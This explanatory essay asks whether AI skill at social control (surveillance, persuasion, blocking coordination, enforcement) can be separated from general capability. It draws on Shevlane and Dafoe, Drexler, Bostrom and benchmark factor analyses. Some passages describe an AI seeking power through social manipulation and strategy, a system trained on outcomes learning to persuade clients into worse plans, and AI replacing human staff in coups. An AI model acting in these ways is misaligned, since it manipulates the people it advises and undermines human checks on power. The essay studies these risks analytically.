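# Can skill at social control be separated from general ability in AI systems?

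## What social control, general ability and separability mean

Social control means getting a population to behave as a controller wants. Governments, and sometimes companies, do this by watching people, persuading them, keeping them from organising and enforcing rules on them. They now use AI systems for parts of each task, and many of these systems also write software, translate documents and solve mathematical problems. The question is whether skill at control is separate from general ability, or whether any system able enough to be widely useful will also be good at control.

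Suppose a police office hears that a large protest is coming and wants to find and stop its organiser. The staff must collect posts about the protest, link the anonymous accounts behind them to a real person, judge whether that person means to lead a march or is only complaining, predict how many people will turn out, send warnings to those likely to come, and detain the organiser. Which of these steps need a special skill?

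Most of these steps look ordinary on their own. Marketing firms collect posts every day. Fraud investigators link accounts to names, and historians who attribute unsigned pamphlets do something similar. Judging intent is reading comprehension, helped by some knowledge of slang, irony and local politics. Predicting turnout is forecasting, and a good warning is persuasive writing. Detention mostly takes officers, vehicles and a legal power of arrest. If social control involves a special skill, it lies either in one or two of the steps, most likely identification and persuasion, or in combining them all into one operation, though combining many steps in this way is a large part of what people mean by general ability.

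Some chains of control need no general ability. *The Machinery of Power* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of a speed camera, which measures a car's speed by radar and compares it with the limit. If the car is too fast, the camera photographs it and reads the number plate, and a central computer looks up the driver and generates a letter with the fine. This works because the rule is a number. A numerical rule can't determine whether someone in a crowd is rioting or trying to reach the shops. Shevlane and Dafoe compare such judgements to a court's use of a phrase like "reasonable care", which takes background knowledge and strong reasoning. The protest case has both kinds of step. A program that only matches faces could supply the organiser's name, but it could not tell a plan from a joke.

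A researcher can test each step separately. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, scores a step when the model has no help with the earlier steps, when it is given their correct results, and when it is given false ones. In an invented example, a model identifies the organiser in 30% of trials unaided and in 85% when told which accounts belong together. This model is weak at linking accounts but judges intent fairly well. The condition with false results matters most to the public, because one wrong link early in the chain can send officers to the wrong address.

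### The four parts of social control

Sociologists often use "social control" broadly enough to include the manners children learn at home. The narrower sense requires a controller with a purpose and has four parts. Surveillance is finding out who people are, what they are doing and what they are likely to do next. Persuasion is changing what people believe or want so that they choose what the controller prefers. Preventing coordination is keeping people from acting together, for example by deleting posts that name a meeting place or removing the one person everybody trusts. Enforcement is applying rules through penalties or force. *Social movements and social media*, a review of two decades of scholarship, similarly groups repression, censorship, surveillance and disinformation under top-down authoritarianism.

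The parts of social control overlap. A text message saying that the police know about a planned march may persuade some people, frighten others with the threat of a penalty and, if it reaches enough phones, stop the march from forming. Speed limits and quarantines are also attempts to make a population behave in a certain way, so control is not always sinister. Most of the skills involved are dual use, meaning they can serve harmless or harmful ends.

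The idea underneath is power, and the standard definition comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The word "otherwise" matters for measurement. Dahl expressed the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities,

M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the chance that B does the thing if A acts and p₂ the chance that B does it if A does not. In his own example a professor threatens to fail a student who does not read a certain book over the holidays, and the chance of the student's reading it rises from 0.01 to 0.99, so M is 0.98. Now suppose that 60% of the people who receive a police warning stay at home, but that 58% would have stayed at home anyway. M is only 0.02, however well a model wrote the warnings. A control skill is any ability of an AI system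 that helps with one of the four parts, and evidence for it should ideally take this form, a comparison with what people would have done without the system.

### General ability

General ability is competence across many unrelated tasks, including long ones that need planning and tool use. A face-matching program has almost none, however accurate it is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems with a good deal of general ability, which learn patterns from large amounts of data and can therefore do a variety of tasks, whereas older software served one function.

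Developers build such a system in stages. In pre-training, they train a model on a large and varied body of text, images or other data, which gives it broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples or rewards for good outputs, to shape its behavior or improve a particular skill. An AI agent is a model set up to plan and act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines agents by their capacity to pursue goals through many uncertain steps, and to interact with their environment, with little or no human oversight. An agent could handle the protest case, up to the arrest, as a single task.

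### Three senses of "separable"

Let C be a model's score on tests of control skill and G its score on tests of general ability. G might be an average over many benchmarks, or the general factor, which is the single statistical dimension that explains most of the variation in models' scores. People who call control skill "separable" may mean any of three things.

- Separable in scores: C varies between models with the same G, by more than measurement error would produce.
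- Separable in training: a developer can train a model so that C rises while G stays where it is.
- Separable by removal: a developer can intervene on a model so that C falls while G stays where it is, and the loss lasts, even when someone later retrains the model or works hard to get the skill back.

Separability in training and separability by removal are both stronger claims than separability in scores. If training raises C and leaves G unchanged, the models before and after training have equal G and different C, so separability in training implies separability in scores, at least for that pair. Removal implies it in the same way. Separability in scores implies neither of the other two. Two models might differ in C because only one was trained in persuasion, but that difference would not show how to remove the skill from either model.

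Being able to train skill at social control separately doesn't guarantee being able to remove it separately. A generally able model probably starts with some of this skill, even if nobody meant to give it any, because it can read, write, search and plan. Post-training can add to that skill without changing anything else, but removing what the model started with may require weakening those general abilities.

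The phrase "C falls" is also ambiguous, because a test score can drop in more than one way. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a model that can no longer do a task from one that still does it on some attempts. In its example, a model tries ten task instances four times each, and at first solves nine every time and the tenth never. After one kind of loss, it solves six instances every time and the other four never. After another, it solves nine instances on some attempts but none on all four. Average success could fall to 60% in both cases, with 24 successes in 40 attempts, but in the second case the model can still solve every instance it could solve before.

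For a user who can try again, unreliability is a weak safeguard. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) gives the arithmetic: if a model solves a problem with probability p on one attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose an intervention cuts a model's chance of naming the organiser from 60% to 2%. If the model is tested with one attempt, the skill seems to be gone. But in a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one correct name is about 87%, and a police office that can check names against its own records may be able to tolerate the wrong ones. This calculation slightly overstates the user's chances, because real attempts are seldom independent and some tasks allow no second try. For example, a clumsy warning puts its reader on guard. Still, removing a skill in the strict sense means removing the occasional successes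 too.

### Double dissociation

Psychologists who study brain injury have long faced a similar problem when a patient loses one ability and keeps another, and they must work out whether the two were ever distinct. A single case is weak evidence that they were, because the lost ability may just have been the harder one. In 1955 the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed a better test, the double dissociation, in which one patient does well on the first task and badly on the second, and another patient shows the reverse. Roughly, two skills are distinct if each can be found without the other.

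Martin Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), gives a well-known example from memory research. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat a string of six digits. This fitted the theory of the time, that everything reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. After a severe head injury, a later patient, KF, could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new material normally. When the psychologist Tim Shallice first heard of KF's case, he said it was theoretically impossible. Together, the two cases moved opinion towards a model in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material.

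The test requires a crossover between patients, where A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other. A single resource cannot produce that pattern. It can produce a weaker one, where A does better on the first task than on the second and B does the opposite. Davies, following Shallice, shows how this could happen if performance on one task holds up under mild damage and then collapses, while performance on the other declines steadily. A, with mild damage, might then beat B on both tasks. Similarly, if an AI model's C depended only on its G and never fell as G rose, no model could beat another on C while losing to it on G, so one reliable crossover would refute that assumption. Finding a small model that is better at persuasion than at mathematics and a large one with the opposite profile would not refute it, because the large model might still be better at both.

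A crossover still doesn't prove that two skills depend on separate mechanisms. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts and another with the reverse allergy. Their allergies would not show that prawns and peanuts have separate digestive systems. Crossovers can also occur without separate modules in artificial neural networks, the family to which today's models belong. *Commentary on Thomas* describes a network that David Plaut trained in 1995 to get from written words to their meanings. Damage to one set of connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to another set hurt concrete words more, though the network had no separate module for either. Juola and Plunkett (2000), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism and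 attributed them to the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who compares dozens of models on noisy tests should expect a few crossovers by chance.

Davies does not consider these problems fatal. Double dissociation supports the claim of separate parts by making it the better explanation, though it does not rule out others. But the method also assumes that all healthy people share one mental architecture, and AI systems do not share one. If a face-matching program beats a language model at identification and loses to it at everything else, that is a double dissociation, but a developer can learn almost nothing from it about whether identification could be removed from the language model.

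For this reason, the question is better split into two, each needing its own answer. Control without generality means a system that is good at a control task and little else. Speed cameras are already a modest example. Generality without control means a generally able system that is poor at control tasks, even when someone tries to make it perform them well.

For policy on general models, generality without control matters more than control without generality. If it is achievable, a developer can sell or publish a capable model without also supplying a tool for social control, and a law could reasonably require this. If it is not, every capable model is also a potential tool for control, and governments and developers have to work on who uses it and for what. Control without generality matters for the trade in narrow tools such as face matching, but a ban on those would do little to stop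 an office that can do the same work with a general model.

### Ability, willingness and means

The phrase "even when someone tries" rules out the common shortcut of treating a refusal as a lack of ability. A commercial model may well refuse to unmask a protest organiser, but this shows only its willingness, which is shorthand for how training has shaped its responses to requests of that kind. The same model might do the job for a user who splits it into innocent-looking pieces, or who retrains the model on examples of compliance. A value of C that counts refusals as failures therefore mixes willingness with ability, and a claim of removal needs the score that a determined user could reach. Willingness without ability is also common. For example, a model may readily produce a worthless forecast of turnout.

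Means are the resources the user brings. Dahl distinguished the base of a person's power from the use he makes of it, and gave an American president's veto and patronage as examples of a base. Shevlane and Dafoe speak of "background power resources" such as legal authority, money and reputation. The speed camera in their example would be useless if no local authority had the right to issue fines. In the protest case, the means are phone records, identity files, camera feeds and the power of arrest. A student with the same model as the police office has the same C and can perhaps link a few public accounts, but she cannot make a telephone company open its records or detain anyone.

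A successful crackdown is poor evidence that the model used in it was skilled. A mediocre system with a complete population register may find an organiser sooner than an excellent one with only public posts. To compare control skill fairly, a researcher would have to keep the data and authority the same and change only the model, which is easy enough in a laboratory but hard in a police force.

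## Three answers to the question

People who write about AI and power answer the question in three ways. On the general-skill view, any system capable enough to be widely useful can also help with social control, because both kinds of work draw on the same abilities. On the separate-skills view, social control takes several distinct skills, and a developer can train some of them without training the others. On the resources view, the model matters much less than the data, legal authority and loyal staff that support it, and how people react to being controlled.

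All three views allow that a system can help control people without having general ability, as a speed camera does. They differ over whether a system can have general ability without being skilled at social control. On the general-skill view, this is impossible. On the separate-skills view, a careful developer could build such a system. On the resources view, building one would change little, because an office with phone records and the power of arrest could control people even with a worse model.

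### Control skill is general skill

Shevlane and Dafoe give the fullest argument for the general-skill view, in the unpublished 2021 paper that contains the speed camera example. They call AI a "general-purpose power technology". In economics, a general-purpose technology is an invention that affects many sectors of the economy. Shevlane and Dafoe mean one that changes how people exercise power in many settings. Writing, cameras and locks are earlier examples. Their argument has four premises, some stronger than others.

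One answer starts from the claim that exercising power means performing tasks. Somebody has to watch a suspect, judge whether he broke an order, and write a warning or block a road. A machine that does one of these tasks better or more cheaply lets its owner exercise more power. For example, the US government took seven years to tabulate its 1880 census, but with punched-card machines it tabulated the more complicated 1890 census in two. In Britain, the same machines made it practical for the 1911 census to add a question about the number of children born in each household and to compare the answers with the father's occupation. Officials wanted this information for future eugenic policies.

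Some power needs no task. For example, a tenant may keep quiet because she guesses what her landlord would do, though he has never threatened her. Shevlane and Dafoe write in their abstract that people can exercise power only through tasks, but in the body of the paper they say that the powerful party must play an active role "in many cases". They also leave out ideology and "structural power", the advantage people have because of their position in society. They answer this criticism by saying that the kind of power they describe is still widespread and important. The narrower claim is enough for social control, because surveillance, persuasion, preventing coordination and enforcement are all tasks that someone must do.

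The next premise is that people exercise power through four kinds of intervention, which share much of their information processing.

| Intervention | How it works | Example | What someone must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Makes an act impossible or very hard | Facebook Messenger blocks certain links | Does this message contain a banned link? |
| Incentive | Rewards or punishes an act | Uber suspends drivers who accept too few trips | Who did what, and does the rule apply? |
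| Instruction | Tells someone who will obey what to do | A government directs its diplomats by telegraph | What is happening there, and what is the best move? |
| Persuasion | Changes what someone wants or believes | A state tailors its emails about unpaid tax | Who should get a message, and what will move them? |

In each intervention, someone collects data about a person, works out what the data mean and what to do, and then acts. AI helps mainly with the second stage. This stage is nearly the same for restrictions and incentives, since both require judging whether an act falls under a rule. But instructions require planning and persuasion requires writing, so the overlap between interventions is uneven. The last stage varies most, from sending a letter to locking a door.

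These interventions match the four parts of social control only roughly. Preventing coordination is mostly restriction, and enforcement mostly uses punishment as an incentive. Surveillance supplies the first two stages of everything else. Instructions seem not to fit, because Shevlane and Dafoe assume that whoever receives one will obey. That assumption suits the controller's own organisation, where a commander tells officers which square to clear.

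Shevlane and Dafoe then name four abilities of AI systems that help with every kind of intervention. Handling varied data means interpreting text, images and sound and converting between them, such as by transcribing and translating a phone call. Identification means working out who someone is from their face, voice, writing style or way of walking. Evaluation means sorting behavior into categories, such as hate speech or not, or scoring it, such as by rating how offensive a comment is from 0 to 100. The last ability is predicting how a person will respond to different versions of an intervention. Advertisers use it to choose the advert a user will probably click on, but it could also help enforce rules. A speed camera issues fines without predicting whether they reduce accidents, so the local authority has to find that out. A more capable system could predict the effect and choose where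 the cameras go.

This part of the argument is somewhat circular. Shevlane and Dafoe say that they picked the abilities with the widest application and left out others, including robotics and generating text and images, so it is not surprising that each ability on the list serves all four interventions. The omissions matter because persuasion depends heavily on generating text, and physical enforcement may come to depend on robots. The argument still supports a weaker claim, that much of the thinking behind any intervention is the kind people also do elsewhere.

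Identification is the least convincing of the four abilities. A filter that blocks a banned link doesn't need to know who sent it, and programs without any general ability can match faces. Shevlane and Dafoe call identification overrated compared with the other three abilities, and say it has less room to grow as AI improves.

The final premise is that these abilities come from the centre of AI research. Shevlane and Dafoe trace all four to core topics such as computer vision, language processing and planning. They reject as a fallacy some researchers' view that the relevant work is confined to a small surveillance subfield, with papers on lip-reading and on recognising the faces of oppressed groups. Their best example is the transformer, a network design that first became prominent in language processing and that researchers then applied to images and DNA with much the same training approach.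 They also noted a suggestion that large language models such as GPT-3 were beginning to acquire a general understanding of how the world works. Such an understanding would help in predicting people's reactions, and it might let an agency without a huge private data set do what only large advertisers could do before. General models have improved greatly since 2021, so this part of the argument is stronger now.

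But AI systems can come from the same field of research without sharing a skill. Engineers use similar methods to build a face matcher and a translation program, and neither program can do the other's job. Even when skills within one system share components, the skill of combining those components might still be isolated. A pianist may read music fluently and play beautifully from memory, yet stumble when sight-reading an unfamiliar score. She already has the abilities that sight-reading combines and uses them for other things, but she can practise sight-reading separately. Skill at control could be similar. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI has many uses in exercising power, but they do not claim that nobody can build a general system without those uses.

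Someone who holds the general-skill view can reply that general systems are meant to combine abilities. If a model can collect posts, compare accounts and judge intent, but cannot combine these steps to search for a protest organiser, the user can write out the steps. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the model worse at the steps themselves or at following a plan, which would also make it worse at fraud investigation and market research. This reply works well for office work that involves collecting and sorting information. It works less well for persuasion, where the difficulty may lie in sensing what will move a particular reader, an ability that a list of steps cannot provide.

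### Control skill is a bundle of separate skills

The evidence for separate skills begins with narrow machines such as face matchers. Drexler (2019) builds a general theory from such cases in *Reframing Superintelligence*, which opposes the common picture of advanced AI as a single all-purpose mind. He defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a text or proving a theorem. He expects that developers will, or easily could, use substantially distinct systems for different services, such as computer hacking and military strategy. General intelligence would then belong to the whole pool of services, including those that develop new services, and no single system would need to have it.

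Drexler's main reason is the usual argument for the division of labour. Organic chemistry and customer relations have little knowledge in common, so it is efficient to learn them separately. Specialisation can also appear inside a system trained on one task. In a translation network from 2017, one component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small subnetworks, which came to specialise during training without anyone assigning them roles. Drexler takes this to show how natural the division of labour is. But the subnetworks specialised in peculiar details of grammar and meaning rather than in recognisable jobs, so developers have less reason to hope that they can find the part of a model responsible for persuasion.

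Drexler also describes how a pool of narrow services could look like one broad system from outside. A network turns each task and each service into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and compares them by the cosine of the angle between them,

cos θ = (t · s) / (|t| |s|),

where t is the vector for the task and s the vector for the service. Two unrelated vectors with hundreds of entries nearly always give a value close to 0, so a value well above 0 signals a match, and the task goes to the service that matches best. Drexler compares services to tiles. A broad service covers a large area and a narrow one a small area, and a gap is a set of tasks for which nobody has built a service yet.

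Developers might not be able to separate general ability from skill at social control just by leaving out the services for persuasion and identification. Drexler's pool also includes services that build other services, and he expects them to fill gaps on demand. If they can build anything, the omitted services would stay missing only as long as the system refused to build them, so the safeguard would depend on its willingness rather than its ability.

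The philosopher Nick Bostrom faces a similar difficulty. *Superintelligence* (2014) lists six tasks that would matter to an AI system trying to gain power: intelligence amplification (making AI systems, including itself, more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom calls outstanding skill at any of them a superpower. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that a skill counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capability of the rest of civilisation. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology and persuading them, which makes it narrower than social control. Bostrom puts creating a surveillance system under technology research and defeating intelligent opponents under strategizing, so an AI system seeking social control would want at least three of the six.

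A list of this kind suggests that the skills are separate, and Bostrom allows for lopsided systems. He thinks an early system might roughly resemble a clever but socially inept person, though he warns against imagining advanced AI that way. He does not expect the profile to last, because a system good enough at AI research could build the social skills it lacked, and one good enough at strategy could find another way to get them. He also suspects that any single superpower requires roughly human-level general intelligence. Human users could fill gaps in a system's skills too. For example, a police office whose model programs brilliantly but persuades badly could use it to help train one that persuades well.

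However, developers have some choice about what they reward, and Drexler shows how much this can matter in systems that give advice. Let q be the chance that a client follows a piece of advice and v the value of the result if she does, and assume for simplicity that advice she ignores is worth nothing. If the developer rewards results, the system's expected reward is qv. In an invented example, an excellent plan is worth 10, but clients follow it only 30% of the time, so its expected reward is 3. A mediocre plan is worth 6, but the system presents it so seductively that 90% of clients follow it, so its expected reward is 5.4. Training on results therefore favours the mediocre plan and the seductive presentation. If the developer rewards v alone, the excellent plan gets the higher reward, and the system gains nothing by influencing whether the client follows it.

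Drexler adds that competition may undermine this, because customers tend to choose advice that appeals to them. A controller who wants obedience would also reward q on purpose. And leaving persuasion unrewarded in later training does not remove what a model learned about it in pre-training. *Risks from AI persuasion* lists the blunter option of not building anything too competent at persuasion. That would require the developer to raise general ability while keeping the control skill low.

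Large general models are the hardest fact for the separate-skills view to explain. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 essay on Drexler's theory of "comprehensive AI services", points out that training a new model for every task is extremely wasteful. Developers instead train one foundation model on broad data and adapt it to almost any job with little extra computation. The essay estimates that adequate performance takes about 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. Suppose that adapting a finished model takes a thousandth as many. A hundred separate models would take 10²⁷ operations, while one foundation model with a hundred adaptations would take 1.1 × 10²⁵, about ninety times fewer. This saving gives developers a reason to build systems with many skills, whether or not the buyer wants them all. One commenter on the essay says that the field could have developed as Drexler described but has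 instead produced three big laboratories with three big models.

Drexler accepts much of this. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, written in 2023 after the arrival of large language models, he says that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, and that a single technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He replies that "generality facilitates specialization". Because a general model is easy to adapt, companies turn it into many focused products, which are cheaper and more reliable than the unadapted model. A participant in the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* makes the same point about people, saying that a human assistant can be good at many things but the economy still divides work into distinct jobs. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler adds that systems with many components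 have become dominant and that coordinating them has become central.

This reply shows that the jobs are separate, but not that the skills are. A translator hired only to translate can still write a threatening letter, and a general model in a narrow role keeps whatever else it learned. If the components of a larger system are copies of one model with different instructions, the user may only need to change the instructions. The separation is clearer when a component is itself narrow. A company can sell a general assistant without a face-matching program or a population register, and users can't add either one by changing the instructions. The separate-skills view is therefore strongest for identification, where Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is weakest.

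### The scarce thing lies outside the model

Both of these views assume that the model's skill is what matters. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similarly large gain in power. Bostrom had likened the relation between a superintelligent machine and a human to that between a human and a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. An elephant has a far bigger brain than a mouse but does not govern mice. A participant in the reading group adds that human capabilities have grown hugely in the last 20,000 years while human intelligence has not, and attributes the growth to accumulated knowledge and technology.

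Shevlane and Dafoe partly agree. They describe the performance of tasks as "necessary but rarely sufficient" for exercising power, which also takes background power resources. States and large firms have most of these resources and are best placed to collect data. They therefore write that the spread of AI will not necessarily spread power, and that in many areas it will strengthen those who already have authority. This is essentially the resources view, though they also hold their claim about AI and see no conflict between the two.

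A small calculation shows how the two fit together. In the case of the protest organiser, let d be the chance that the controller's data contain a usable trace of the organiser, s the chance that the model finds the trace if it is there, and e the chance that officers act on the result. If these chances multiply, the controller succeeds with probability

P = d × s × e.

With invented values of d = 0.4, s = 0.6 and e = 0.9, P is about 0.22. A much better model, with s at 0.9, raises P to about 0.32. If the police keep the old model but obtain everyone's phone records, so that d doubles to 0.8, P rises to about 0.43. If the officers refuse to act, e is 0, so P is 0 however good the model is.

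The same formula also limits the resources view. Raising s by half raises P by half whatever the other two values are, so skill still matters when something else is scarce. But a model that already finds nine traces in ten has little left to improve, and if every government can buy that model, differences between governments will come from data, law and staff. The resources view should therefore fit best where good models are common. It should fit worst where a controller has long had the data but nobody to analyse them, such as a security service with millions of hours of recorded calls, because a general model supplies the missing skill.

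People's reactions are harder to put into a formula, because people adapt. In the reading group's discussion, one participant worries about a narrow AI system that trades shares so well that it wins its owners much of the world's wealth. Another answers that the world would sooner close the stock markets and require buyers to sign on paper in person. In that scenario the system fails despite its skill, because the other traders leave the market. Subjects of a government cannot leave so easily, but they can stop posting, meet in person or say what they think the authorities want to hear, which leaves even a very good model with less honest data.

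The best objection to the resources view is that AI could replace loyal staff. Every controller so far has needed people to carry out orders, and *Liberty by Design*, a long essay on automation and political power, describes how this need acts as a check. Most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order, and companies, governments and armies all fail if the people in them walk out. The essay warns that automation could remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how political and military leaders could replace their personnel entirely with AI systems loyal to them alone, and would then no longer need human supporters for a coup. A model would then provide a resource that used to lie outside it. In the calculation above, e would depend on how a developer had trained the machines rather than on the conscience of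 officers.

Bostrom makes a more sweeping version of the objection, in which a superintelligent system could get by with a single human accomplice until it had built its own machines. Both versions concern AI more advanced than anything now in use, and Forethought specifies "sufficiently advanced AI". Someone who holds the resources view can reply that replacing staff only changes what is scarce. The leader now needs robots, computing power, and control over whoever trains and maintains the systems, and he still needs the population to react as he hopes. The reply is fair, but it concedes a good deal, because a leader can order machines in bulk and doesn't have to win the loyalty of each one, as he would with human officers. Clerical work doesn't even require robots, so a ministry that once employed hundreds of people to read letters could replace its most reluctant readers without anyone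 noticing.

### What the disagreement turns on

Four questions divide the three views, and a fifth arises if nobody can remove a control skill from a model.

If models that score higher on general tasks also tend to score higher on control tasks, that would give the general-skill view only limited support. The correlation could arise because a single ability underlies both scores, or because the leading developers train their models in everything at once. In the latter case, a developer who made different training choices might produce a model with a different pattern of scores. It would count against the general-skill view if one model reliably did better than another on control tasks but worse on general tasks.

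Persuasion is a good test of whether a developer can train a control skill alone, because researchers can reward a model for changing people's minds and then check whether it has also become better at mathematics or programming. If only its persuasion improved, that would show that a developer can add to the skill separately, but not that a model could be generally capable without it.

Laboratory tests are of little use for finding out how far social control in practice depends on general ability. The evidence has to come from what police forces, censors and ministries do. If they rely mainly on narrow tools such as face matching, the abilities of general models matter less than the current debate suggests. If they are using general models to read and judge material, Shevlane and Dafoe's emphasis on evaluation looks right. On the resources view, agencies with the same software will get very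 different results, depending on their data and their powers.

Even if social control draws on general skill, a developer might still be able to remove a control skill from a model permanently. Whether this is possible bears most directly on whether a model can have general ability without skill at social control. Removing one skill would not show that the others can be removed. A body of facts may be easier to remove than skill at reading people without harming other abilities, because a model uses that skill in every tactful answer it gives.

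If removal fails, developers and governments can still try to limit use. Developers can train a model to refuse, watch for misuse and choose their customers, and governments can restrict the data and legal powers that make the skill effective. The resources view, which began as a reason to pay less attention to models, also supports this approach. If control needs phone records and a power of arrest, a court can withhold both without changing the model. This works only if the court is independent of the controller and officers obey it.

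## What test scores say about one ability or many

If a single ability underlies most of what AI models do, a model that scores higher than others on one test should usually score higher on other tests too. Researchers look for this pattern in scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks marked in a fixed way. Their main tool is principal component analysis, which reduces each model's many scores to a few weighted sums. The small table here illustrates the method with invented scores for four models on three tests.

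| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Persuasion | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | −1.83 | −0.63 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 | −0.77 | 1.26 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.29 | −0.63 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 | 2.32 | 0.00 |

The analyst puts the tests on one scale by subtracting each test's average (here 50) and dividing by its standard deviation (about 22.4). A score of 80 becomes 1.34 and a score of 20 becomes −1.34. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the whole table has a variance of 3. The analyst then looks for the weights that spread the models out as far as possible along a single line, with the rule that the squares of the weights must add up to 1. In this table the answer is

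first component = 0.64 × mathematics + 0.54 × programming + 0.54 × persuasion.

This sum has a variance of 2.35, which is 78% of the total. The analyst repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with this first component and finds 0.71 × programming − 0.71 × persuasion, which accounts for another 20%. A third component accounts for the last 2%.

When one component dominates and all its weights are positive, as here, researchers call it a general factor. (Strictly, a factor comes from factor analysis, a related method for explaining only the variance the tests share.) But B scores 20 points higher than C at programming and 40 points lower at persuasion, the kind of crossover psychologists look for in brain injuries. A large general factor therefore doesn't rule out models that are unusually strong or weak at a control skill relative to their general ability.

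### One large component and a small second one

The research organisation Epoch AI combines 39 benchmarks into a single index of general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the underlying scores. The first component explains about half the variance, and its main weights are all positive and fairly even. The second component is barely larger than random data of the same shape would produce. It has positive weights on tests where a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark.

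The five models that scored highest on this second component were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this fits Anthropic's known priorities. The company worked on agents that write software, and its 2024 and 2025 models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If so, a developer's choices can shift a model's profile, though apparently not by much. The analysis filled gaps in the table with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look tidier than they are.

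In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI compared how models ranked on each pair of tests. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. If the categories measured quite different abilities, the gap should be much wider. However, some pairs of tests had as few as five models in common.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component explained 90% of the variance among the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks studied. This share is much larger than Epoch's, partly because Krakauer used fewer tests. With five unrelated tests, an average component explains 20% of the variance, and with a few dozen it explains about 3%. Krakauer's tests also cover a narrower range of skills, since two are of mathematics, two of academic knowledge and one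 of programming.

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from splitting the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component accounts for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 80% among seven released in the following months. It accounts for 64% among four models released after September 2024, when developers had begun to sell reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But three components can always reproduce a table of four models exactly, so the first must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are pure noise. When Krakauer instead added newer models in order of release without removing the old ones, the share stayed above 90% throughout. The evidence that the general factor is breaking up is therefore weak.

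Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the five-test table. The remaining scores correlated at −0.24 on average, which he takes as a sign of specialised groups of abilities under the general factor. But the subtraction itself explains nearly all of that average. If the five tests have equal weights and each model's remaining scores must add up to zero, a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others, and the average correlation comes out at about −0.25. It is more interesting that hard mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

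Earlier studies seem to conflict. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests. According to Krakauer, it explains about 66% of the variance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that their capabilities are "not monolithic". They found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), predicting the next word (31%) and reasoning (17%).

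The conflict is smaller than it looks. The 27 tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and from that figure alone the first principal component must take at least

(1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 ≈ 58%

of the variance. The same scores can appear as one large dimension or as three overlapping ones, depending on how the analyst divides them up. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used a more generous rule for keeping factors and got eight from 60 models and 44 tasks, including one that they labelled social and ethical judgement. It would be a mistake to treat any of these numbers as a count of the abilities inside a model.

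Burnell and colleagues' results are a hint that post-training can raise one ability while lowering another, which bears on whether developers can train skills separately. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on predicting the next word (−0.50). Both figures are rough because they come from 29 models, and the models with and without this training also differed in other ways.

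### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch describes two possible worlds that could explain why one dimension captures so much of the variation in test scores. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the contingent world, models have many independent abilities that each take separate work to improve, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all.

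Test scores can look much the same whether AI systems have one general ability or many separate ones. Suppose a company improves its models' mathematics by buying worked solutions and their persuasion by buying transcripts of debates, and neither purchase helps with the other skill. If the company buys more of both every year, each new model will beat the last at both. An analyst would find that one component explains most of the variation in scores, although nothing inside the models connects the two skills.

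In the deep world, where one general skill underlies both mathematics and persuasion, nobody can raise a model's mathematics while holding its persuasion down. In the contingent world, where the two rise together because companies train for both, a company can stop buying debates as training data, though the model keeps whatever it learned about persuasion in pre-training.

Epoch regards its second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence. On the other side, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, even though developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also do nearly as well at a large programming task in rare programming languages as in common ones. In August 2026 Epoch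 still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

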